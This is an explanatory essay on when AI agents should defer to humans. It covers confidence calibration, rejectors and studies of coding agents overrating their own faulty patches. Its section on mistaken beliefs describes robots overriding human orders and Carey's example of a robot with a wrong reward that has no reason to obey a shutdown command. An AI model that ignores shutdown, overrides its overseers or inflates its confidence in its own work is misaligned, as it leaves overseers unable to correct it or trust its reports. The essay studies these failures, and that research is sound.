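# Shared blind spots: when a model misjudges its own need to defer, and whether a separately trained rejector helps

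## What does it mean for a model to judge its own need to defer?

Deferral, also called escalation, means handing a case to a human or a stronger system instead of acting on it. An AI system that works with little supervision needs a rule for when to defer. Under the simplest rule, the system estimates how likely it is to be right and defers when the estimate is low. But the same model produces both the work and the estimate, so both may be wrong on the same cases. The alternative is to give the decision to a second predictor trained on records of the first model's mistakes.

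Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit source code, that an online shop charges some customers tax twice. The agent finds a function that looks responsible, rewrites four lines and runs the project's tests, which pass. It can now submit the patch or ask the developer to review it. Asking wastes the developer's time if the patch is right, but submitting a wrong patch exposes customers to a new billing error. The agent could also gather more evidence, for instance by checking more files, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes, but it eventually has to submit or ask.

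The *actor* is the model or agent that does the task. Deferral is *self-judged* when the actor's own confidence determines whether it asks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call or committed change also contains an implicit choice not to escalate.

Coding agents seldom ask for clarification in practice. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to logging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of their prompts. Some of that pushback will concern things no agent could have foreseen, so the gap does not measure missed deferrals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the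 most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some sense of difficulty, though Anthropic adds that the questions may not come at the right moments. Many of the questions also have little to do with doubt about correctness. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

### The cost rule

How sure should the agent be before it submits? Write c_l for the cost of deferring (the developer's time), c_w for the cost of a wrong action, and p for the probability that the patch is right. Suppose that a right action costs nothing and that the developer, when asked, always settles the case correctly. Submitting then costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, and deferring costs c_l whatever happens. Deferring is cheaper when c_l is smaller than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

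p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

If a review costs 1 unit and a faulty patch costs 4, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. At p = 0.9, submitting costs 0.4 units on average, less than a review, so the agent should submit. At p = 0.6, submitting costs 1.6 units on average, so the agent should ask for a review. If a faulty patch costs 20 units instead, the threshold rises to 0.95. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well, provided the agent's estimate of p is accurate.

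That proviso matters a great deal because the agent never observes p, only a confidence number that stands in for it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that a constant bias in this number moves the effective threshold. An agent whose confidence is always 0.15 too high will follow the 0.75 rule and still act on patches whose true chance of being right is as low as 0.60. A *confident error* is an error on a case where the actor went ahead because its confidence was above the threshold.

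### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Engineers can use the probability the model assigned to its own answer as a measure of its confidence. In a common variant, they show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability it assigns to the word "True". Both methods need access to the probabilities, which not every commercial interface provides.

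Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires only text and adds little computation. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), reports that models tend to give high, rounded numbers.

The remaining method is to run the same task several times and count how often the results agree. If 12 of 16 attempts make the same change to the tax function, the confidence is 0.75. This multiplies the computation required by the number of attempts, and it requires a way to decide whether two results are the same. Short answers are compared by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Actions are harder to compare. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while an identical call may return a different result once the environment has changed.

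### Ten patches

Two easily confused properties determine whether any of these numbers is good enough to act on. To see the difference, suppose the agent wrote ten patches and gave a confidence for each, and the developer later checked which ones were right.

| Patch | Confidence | Outcome | Error rate if the agent submits this patch and all those above it | Confidence minus 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
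| A | 0.99 | right | 0% | 0.84 |
| B | 0.97 | wrong | 50% | 0.82 |
| C | 0.95 | right | 33% | 0.80 |
| D | 0.93 | right | 25% | 0.78 |
| E | 0.91 | right | 20% | 0.76 |
| F | 0.85 | right | 17% | 0.70 |
| G | 0.80 | right | 14% | 0.65 |
| H | 0.76 | wrong | 25% | 0.61 |
| I | 0.70 | right | 22% | 0.55 |
| J | 0.64 | wrong | 30% | 0.49 |

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. When a calibrated agent gives patches a confidence of 0.8, 80% of them work. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the cases into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share that were right in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. For example, patches A to J form two bins of five. Patches A to E have an average confidence of 0.95 and four of them work, so the gap is 0.15. Patches F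 to J have an average confidence of 0.75 and three of them work, so the gap is also 0.15. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.15, and the agent is overconfident in both bins.

*Discrimination* is how well the confidence ranks right patches above wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right patches and three wrong ones (B, H and J) make 21 pairs. Of the right patches, only A outranks B, six outrank H, and all seven outrank J. So 14 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

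The fourth column of the table traces the *risk-coverage curve*. Coverage is the share of cases on which the agent acts, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Submitting only A gives 10% coverage and no errors. Submitting A to G gives 70% coverage at 14% risk, and submitting everything gives 30% risk. If the confidence scores had ranked all three bad patches last, risk would have stayed at zero up to 70% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ordering as their benchmark and measure how far real systems fall short of it. Here most of the gap comes from patch B, a bad patch ranked near the top.

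Subtracting 0.15 from every confidence, as in the last column, lowers the averages of the two bins to 0.80 and 0.60. These match the share of correct predictions in each bin, so the calibration error drops to zero. But the patches stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.67 and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change.

The correction does change which patches a fixed threshold defers. At a threshold of 0.75, the overconfident agent submits A to H and defers two patches, for a total cost of 10 units (two errors at 4 each and two reviews at 1 each). After the correction, it submits A to E and defers five, a modest improvement to 9. It still submits patch B, now with a confidence of 0.82, and any threshold that stopped B would defer everything except A. Even with hindsight, no threshold on this ordering brings the cost below 7 (submitting A to G and deferring the rest), whereas a perfect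 ordering would bring it to 3.

This result holds beyond the ten invented patches. *Beyond ECE* (2026) states that any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence leaves the area under the curve unchanged, unless it turns distinct scores into ties. Rabanser and Papernot show that such a rescaling also doesn't change which cases a system accepts at a given coverage. They list as exceptions putting scores into a few wide bins, which destroys the order inside each bin, and temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities and can reorder cases slightly. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling improved calibration markedly but left the shortfall from the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because the average reorders the cases.

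A score can also be perfectly calibrated yet useless for deciding when to defer. An agent that gives each of the ten patches a 0.70 is exactly right about its overall success rate, but its scores don't separate good patches from bad ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use such a constant predictor in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration alone is a poor test. They also compare the ways of reading confidence on an open model with 30 billion parameters, using 1,500 short factual questions. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.559 and the probability of "True" reached 0.596, both barely above chance. Agreement across 16 samples reached 0.825 and was also far better calibrated.

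Earlier studies ranked the methods differently, so we can't conclude that sampling is always better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal looks better can depend on how researchers measure the comparison, even when the answers are identical. Anyone who claims that a model "knows when it is wrong" therefore needs to say how researchers read the model's confidence and whether they tested its calibration or its ranking.

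### Rejectors

If the actor's own ranking is poor, a better one has to come from somewhere else. A *rejector* is a separate predictor that decides whether to accept the actor's output or defer the case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the possible designs by what passes between the actor and the rejector when the decision is made.

A *separated* rejector receives only the input. In the coding case, it would read the bug report and the project's files and decide whether to let the agent attempt a patch. It works with any actor and saves the compute that blocked attempts would have used, but it cannot detect anything odd in the patch itself. Hendrickx and colleagues find that designers mostly use it to catch inputs unlike the training data.

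A *dependent* rejector also receives what the actor produced, including the patch, the confidence and perhaps the agent's internal signals. This lets it catch cases that look familiar but that the actor handles badly. The simplest dependent rejector is a threshold on the actor's confidence, and it can be no better than that confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues remark that such a threshold often needs only an accurate ranking of the cases.

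An *integrated* rejector is part of the actor. A single model learns both the task and when to give an extra output that means "defer", so learning one can affect how it learns the other. Building an integrated rejector requires detailed knowledge of the actor and often a new training method.

Whether a rejector is "separated" depends on its inputs, not on how it was trained. A predictor trained afterwards on records of which patches failed is separately trained, but it is a dependent rejector if it takes the patch as input. Conversely, Hendrickx and colleagues describe a rejector that is trained together with another neural network but then runs without that network's output.

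### From the reject option to learning to defer

These ideas are much older than language models. C. K. Chow introduced the reject option in a 1957 paper on character recognition and analysed the trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases rejected in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should predict only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, which is the threshold given above with c equal to c_l / c_w. Selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised in 2010, replaces the rejection penalty with a limit on how often the system may reject. Later work trained a classifier and a rejection function together. These methods account for the human who receives the rejected case at most through a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues added the human to the calculation in 2018 with *learning to defer*, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent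 Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied a training objective whose ideal solution is provably the best possible division of cases between model and human.

Under learning to defer, the system hands over a case when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. If the developer who reviews the tax patch would get it wrong with probability q, deferring costs c_l + q × c_w, and the threshold falls to 1 − q − c_l / c_w. With the earlier costs and a reviewer who errs one time in ten, the threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.75. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds deferral as an extra output of the classifier and trains on samples of the expert's past decisions, so that the model can concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. This requires control over the actor's training, which a company that rents its language model usually lacks. Such a company can still set a threshold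 on the model's confidence or train its own rejector.

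## Why might a model's errors and its confidence in them have the same cause?

Of the three faulty patches among the coding agent's ten, a threshold of 0.80 catches H and J but not B, whose confidence was 0.97. Patch B could be bad luck. It could also come from a single mistake that led the agent to the wrong lines and made it sure of them. The argument against self-judged deferral assumes that such mistakes are common:

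1. Under self-judged deferral, an actor hands over a case only when its confidence is below a threshold.
2. The same learned parameters, working from the same evidence, produce both the answer and the confidence.
3. Some faults in those parameters or that evidence make the answer wrong and also keep the confidence high.
4. Therefore the actor goes ahead on the errors that such faults cause, and these are the errors for which it most needed to ask.

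Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 2 describes how language models work. These two premises don't establish the conclusion without premise 3, because the same parameters also produced patches H and J, where the confidence was low. Four faults might fit premise 3: a misleading feature, training that rewards only right answers, a mistaken belief that also affects the decision whether to ask, and the influence of the actor's own output when it reviews its work.

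### A misleading feature

Suppose most tax bugs in the agent's training data were in functions with "tax" in their name, but the current bug is in the checkout page, which calls a correct tax function twice. The function's name leads the agent to blame the wrong code and also makes the agent confident in that choice.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this problem in five datasets where classifiers were known to rely on a feature that usually, but not always, accompanies the right label. They split each dataset into groups by label and feature. In the X-ray data, one group is patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube. Doctors often treat the condition with a tube, so a classifier can learn to look for tubes and miss untreated patients. The classifiers then abstained on the cases they were least confident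 about. Average accuracy rose in all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often did not benefit.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy on the worst group as abstention rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
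| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Even in MultiNLI, the gap between groups widened. When the classifier abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst group.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues use the *margin*, which is the confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold of τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy on the remaining cases is

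A(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 0.5, the classifier starts with 69% accuracy, and a threshold of 1 raises this to 82%. If the curve is centred on −0.5, the classifier starts at 31% and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 18%, because abstaining removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove this for a broad class of symmetric distributions: accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more, and falls if it starts lower. The worst group in CelebA starts below 50%, as the proof requires for accuracy to fall. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups start above 50% but have a long tail of confident errors, a case the proof doesn't cover.

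In a classifier with two labels, the sign of one number determines the label, and the same number's distance from zero determines the confidence. A misleading feature that pushes the number far to the wrong side of zero therefore causes both the error and the high confidence in it.

The best evidence for a common cause comes from Jones and colleagues, who trained classifiers with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. The groups then had similar accuracy, and abstaining helped the worst group in every dataset. Changing how the classifier treated the misleading feature had reduced both the errors and the misplaced confidence. Group DRO only works if somebody has already identified that feature and labelled it in the training data.

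Language models show a similar pattern. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies in which a surname predicted facts such as a birth city, and varied the strength of that link. The stronger the link, the worse every method of detecting made-up answers performed, including classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They then asked larger models, including GPT-5, factual questions and counted how often the things named in the question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The models' stated confidence rose with this overlap even when the answers were wrong, and so did the agreement between their answers across ten runs. In the two open models they examined internally, most detectors did barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest.

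This part of the study is only correlational, since nobody manipulated the overlap. But it suggests a limit to sampling, the method that did best in Matta and colleagues' comparison. If every run follows the same association, the runs will agree on a wrong answer.

### Training that rewards only right answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a checker rewards the right ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, keeps them calibrated.

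Suppose that for one type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. Supervised training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the example answer. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. If the model instead gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering A and B in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always answering A scores 0.6. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still wrong 40% of the time.

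Xie and colleagues give an argument of this kind but don't prove it. They don't derive what the usual reinforcement learning algorithms converge to, and their argument about supervised training guarantees only that the model matches its training data, which may be wrong or differ from the inputs it receives in use.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that one of the best ways for a model to maximise its expected accuracy is to put all its probability on a single right answer. They claim that any model which maximises expected accuracy must do this unless the training explicitly rewards variety. That claim is too strong, because if two wordings are both right, any split between them earns the full reward. The proof also covers only questions that the model gets right, where certainty does no harm. To explain confident errors, Ma and colleagues add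 that near-certainty carries over to similar questions whose right answer is different.

Xie and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in three ways on the same data. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
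|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but AUROC got worse only under DPO. Calibration improved under both, which they attribute to the rise in accuracy. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the experiment didn't measure its confidence before that. The results therefore show that supervised training can repair a model's confidence, but they don't show that reinforcement learning damaged it.

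The GRPO model's confidence scores had moved towards both extremes, so "overconfidence" isn't quite the right word. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 40% of answers in which the model was least confident had a confidence of practically zero, though between 14% and 30% of them were right.

Ma and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they followed a model through GRPO training. Its average confidence on competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

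The training algorithm may contribute to overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO, but about 0.04 with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO compares the rewards for several answers to the same question and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. When most predictions are above 0.5, the rewards vary more widely if the outcome is "no". Dividing by this larger standard deviation shrinks the penalties that should have held confidence down. Removing the division lowered the calibration error to 0.036.

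Bereket and Leskovec rewarded the model for accurate probabilities, however, so their result doesn't clear training that rewards only right answers. A reward can include both. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such formula,

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.6, stating 0.6 costs 0.24 points on average and stating 1 costs 0.40. With R = z alone, the two statements earn the same.

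If training raises every confidence but keeps the cases in the same order, a developer can undo the harm by recalibrating the scores or raising the threshold. The harm lasts only where different cases end up tied near 0 or 1. Such ties may be why GRPO also lowered the AUROC in the gene experiment, though only from 0.72 to 0.69. A misleading feature is more serious because it gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

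### A mistaken belief about the value of asking

Suppose again that a review costs 1 unit and a faulty patch costs 20, so the threshold is 0.95. The agent has misread how the shop computes tax, and based on that misreading it gives its patch a 0.98 chance of being right. It estimates that submitting will cost 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units on average, less than a review, so it submits. But when the agent misreads the tax logic in this way, only 60% of its patches work, so submitting actually costs 0.4 × 20 = 8 units on average, eight times the cost of a review.

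The misreading also discourages less demanding checks. By the agent's figures, even a perfect test could save at most 0.4 units, so the agent will skip any test that uses more than that, including one that would have exposed the misreading.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in a theoretical model of a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers the person's values from the orders and may override an order that seems to conflict with those values. If its model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. But if its model omits something the person cares about, the robot treats orders that only the missing value could explain as mistakes. It then obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys.

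Milli and colleagues propose that a robot check its own model by obeying for a trial period and counting how often it would have followed a first order if left to its own judgement. The type of robot they recommend should almost always follow a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is bad. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, the check helped robots with missing values and did not hurt the others.

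Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a fault can survive such a check. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. During the trial the person always chooses the good one, which confirms the robot's predictions every time, so the robot passes the check. It then acts on its own and always performs the bad one.

Carey also shows that a wrong reward function can leave a robot with no reason to obey a shutdown command. In one example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 or 54. This robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the person, so an instruction to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average value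 by 2.5, while the other 95% can add at most 1.9. A robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands is worth 0.9. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

These robots calculate the value of every option, but language models may not. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used models' escalation behaviour to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy and the accuracy at which it stops escalating. The two were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy but was still cautious about acting without escalating, while GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy but acted aggressively. Correcting a model's estimate of its own accuracy would therefore not be enough to make it escalate at the right times.

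### The pull of the actor's own output

When an agent rereads its patch before submitting, the same probabilities that led the model to write the patch also shape its review, so the review is not an independent second opinion. The model gave that text a high probability, and earlier studies cited in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models give better marks to text they find more predictable.

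Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each was to be correct. They kept the text of each patch the same and changed only where it appeared. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, as if a user had sent it, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC was 0.89 when GPT-5 rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it and 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, with ratings rising most for faulty patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, and in a related test of security ratings, more reasoning did not consistently improve results.

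GPT-5's parameters were evidently sufficient to distinguish good patches from bad ones, so premise 2 is too strong here. The problem came from the conversation, and a developer can avoid it by starting a new one. Still, 0.99 is far higher than the figures for short factual questions in Matta and colleagues' study. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and single attempts, and they caution that they did not study longer, more realistic agent runs.

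Fresh conversations helped much less in Tsui (2025), *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own earlier text. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, models reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the error appeared as their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of this gap. But these errors were planted, and the models knew how to correct many of them. When Tsui presented models' real errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge, in which case moving those errors to a new conversation can't help.

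Asking a model for its confidence as it reasons may give no warning of errors either. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) had four open models, with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, state their confidence at each step of a chain of reasoning. Average confidence in the first wrong step ranged from 95.3% to 99.9%, and in more than 91% of cases confidence did not perceptibly drop at that step.

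### Is the conclusion true by definition?

A critic could accept these findings and still call the conclusion trivial. The actor flags cases where its confidence is below the threshold, so any error it doesn't flag is a confident one by definition. Even a perfectly calibrated actor that is 95% sure on each of 1,000 cases will make about 50 errors. If the evidence really leaves a 5% chance of error in every case, no rejector with the same evidence can identify those 50.

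A theorem by Wang and colleagues illustrates the objection. It concerns kernel regression, a statistical method that approximates very wide neural networks. In part of their data, a feature predicts the label correctly 99% of the time. They prove that the model becomes confident there, even about cases it has never seen, and conclude that no fixed confidence threshold can catch its mistakes. But a model that follows the feature is right 99 times out of 100 in that part of the data, so its confidence is justified. The theorem describes the occasional failures of a good rule rather than a fault that made the model's confidence inaccurate.

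The argument is empty unless some other signal could have separated the errors from the correct patches. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases depend on the tax logic that the agent misreads, and that 60% of those patches work. These 100 cases contain 40 errors, and the other 900 contain 10. The agent is still right 95% of the time overall, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem. If each faulty patch counts as a loss of 20 units and each review as a loss of 1, submitting all the patches loses 1,000 units, and so does reviewing all of them. Reviewing only the 100 tax cases loses 300 units, 100 for the reviews and 200 for the 10 remaining errors.

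More generally, write C for the actor's confidence and S for some other signal that is available before it acts. The argument needs an S for which

P(wrong | C, S) ≠ P(wrong | C).

A researcher can test this by taking cases that weren't used to choose the signal S, selecting those in which the actor had nearly the same high confidence, and comparing error rates at different values of S. A clear difference would support the argument. If many varied signals failed to separate the errors in a large sample, that would be evidence against it, although an untried signal might still succeed.

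Xie and colleagues' supervised training suggests that such signals exist. On TriviaQA it raised the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908, while accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%. The training data included the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong. The model could apparently learn to use information about its errors that its original confidence did not reflect.

Even a clear difference in error rates would not prove that the errors and the confidence have the same cause, because the actor might have ignored a useful clue. To establish a common cause, researchers have to remove the suspected fault and check whether the errors and the confidence in them both decline. Of the studies above, Jones and colleagues' retraining comes closest to this test.

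### Human parallels

Psychologists have debated a similar claim since 1999, when Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack the skill to answer a question also lack the skill to judge their answer. Their evidence was that people with low test scores greatly overestimated how well they had done.

The statistical reply is that this pattern can appear even if everyone has equally good insight. Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses that they scored at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average is near the 12th percentile, overestimate themselves by about 48 points. The top quarter, near the 88th, underestimate themselves by about 28. Sorting people by score creates the difference, much as sorting a model's cases into right and wrong makes it look overconfident on the wrong ones.

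According to *Skill and self-knowledge*, research on movement and memory found that unskilled people have less insight into their performance, but that this doesn't inflate their estimates of it. The study then tested Kruger and Dunning's explanation, that poor insight causes overestimation, on a more intellectual task and reports that it failed there too.

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) proposes a model in which choice and confidence depend on two correlated but distinct internal signals, so that judging one's own decision resembles judging someone else's. In simpler models, one signal determines both. A person choosing between two options could then never conclude that they had probably chosen wrongly, because the signal always favours the option they chose. Yet people often notice a mistake as soon as they have made it. With two signals, a person can notice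 an error if noise disturbs only the decision signal. If noise disturbs both signals in the same way, they make the error confidently.

The model also predicts that people judge themselves better once they know what they did. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* confirmed this in two experiments, and in one, people also became less confident after responding. GPT-5 did the opposite in Khullar and colleagues' tests. When its own patch was in the conversation, it rated faulty work more highly and was worse at telling faulty work from good work.

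## How well do current models recognise the tasks they will fail?

A developer could ask the tax-bug agent for its chance of success before it starts, while it works, or once the patch is finished. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked at all three points in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software issues whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. One agent wrote the patch, and a second agent, running the same model in a new conversation, estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the project's files but couldn't run code.

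### Forecasts on hard coding tasks

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before any work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching the patch for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After reading the finished patch, the models overestimated their success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini was even more confident before the work began, when it put its chance of success at 99% on average.

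The developer could correct for this overconfidence by raising the threshold if working patches still ranked above faulty ones, but the AUROCs are close to chance. They are also imprecise, because Gemini solved only 22 tasks and the others not many more. The 95% interval for GPT's reviews runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so GPT may have ranked its patches slightly worse than chance or moderately well. The overconfidence is large enough to be clear despite the small number of solved tasks.

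Across the three models, ordinary reviews gave 72% of faulty patches at least a 0.7 chance of success. A developer who checked only the patches rated below 0.7 would have missed all of these. Kaddour and colleagues also stress that, over all their methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, but only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks were below 0.3. This asymmetry isn't separate evidence of bad ranking, because a reviewer that gave every patch 0.75 would show an even larger one.

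All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing a patch than after, although the differences are within the margin of error. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might get the setting's exact name wrong. The reviewer then read a plausible patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent patch draws attention away from how hard the task was.

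These results are much worse than those of Khullar and colleagues, whose GPT-5 reviewer separated working from faulty patches almost perfectly in a new conversation. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also had a new conversation, so the influence of the model's own earlier text can't explain their failures. The most likely explanation is how the patches were produced. Khullar and colleagues used single attempts, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' patches came from agents that had spent up to 15 minutes exploring a project, and the faults that survive that process are probably harder to spot. A test on only 25 tasks also found that models didn't consistently favour their own patches. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

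### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

In another condition, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to find problems in the patch before asking it for an estimate. Calibration error fell for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per review roughly doubled, to $0.52.

Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop in confidence separately for working and faulty patches, because a uniform drop would also have improved calibration, as it did for the ten tax patches.

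| Model | Average drop on working patches | Average drop on faulty patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

GPT simply lowered its estimates of success overall. Statistically correcting the estimates from its ordinary reviews worked far better, giving a calibration error of 0.01 without any bug search. But the correction leaves the ranking of patches as weak as before. The corrected estimates would be close to the overall success rate of 35%, so under the 0.75 threshold from the tax example, the developer would review almost every patch.

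Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for faulty patches than for correct ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, although neither model's difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of succeeding. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it found that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and the patch failed.

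Asking several models for a forecast didn't expose the overconfidence either. Before starting work, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those agreements were correct. Much of this follows from the overconfidence, because models that predict success on almost every task will agree on almost every task, and will usually be wrong if most tasks fail. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence about whether different models share particular blind spots. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

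### Newer models

A test of models from late 2026 gives a better picture of their ranking. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, control a simulated household robot on 100 tasks. Before starting, each model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave the probability that this forecast was exactly right. The AUROC of these probabilities ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across the models. Since the models generally expected near-complete success, a wrong forecast usually meant a failed task.

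That is well above chance, but the mix of tasks may partly explain it. The tasks ranged from single bodily movements to sequences such as washing one's face and then eating bread. A model that recognised only that longer tasks fail more often would rank them quite well. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are all hard, so that rule would help less there.

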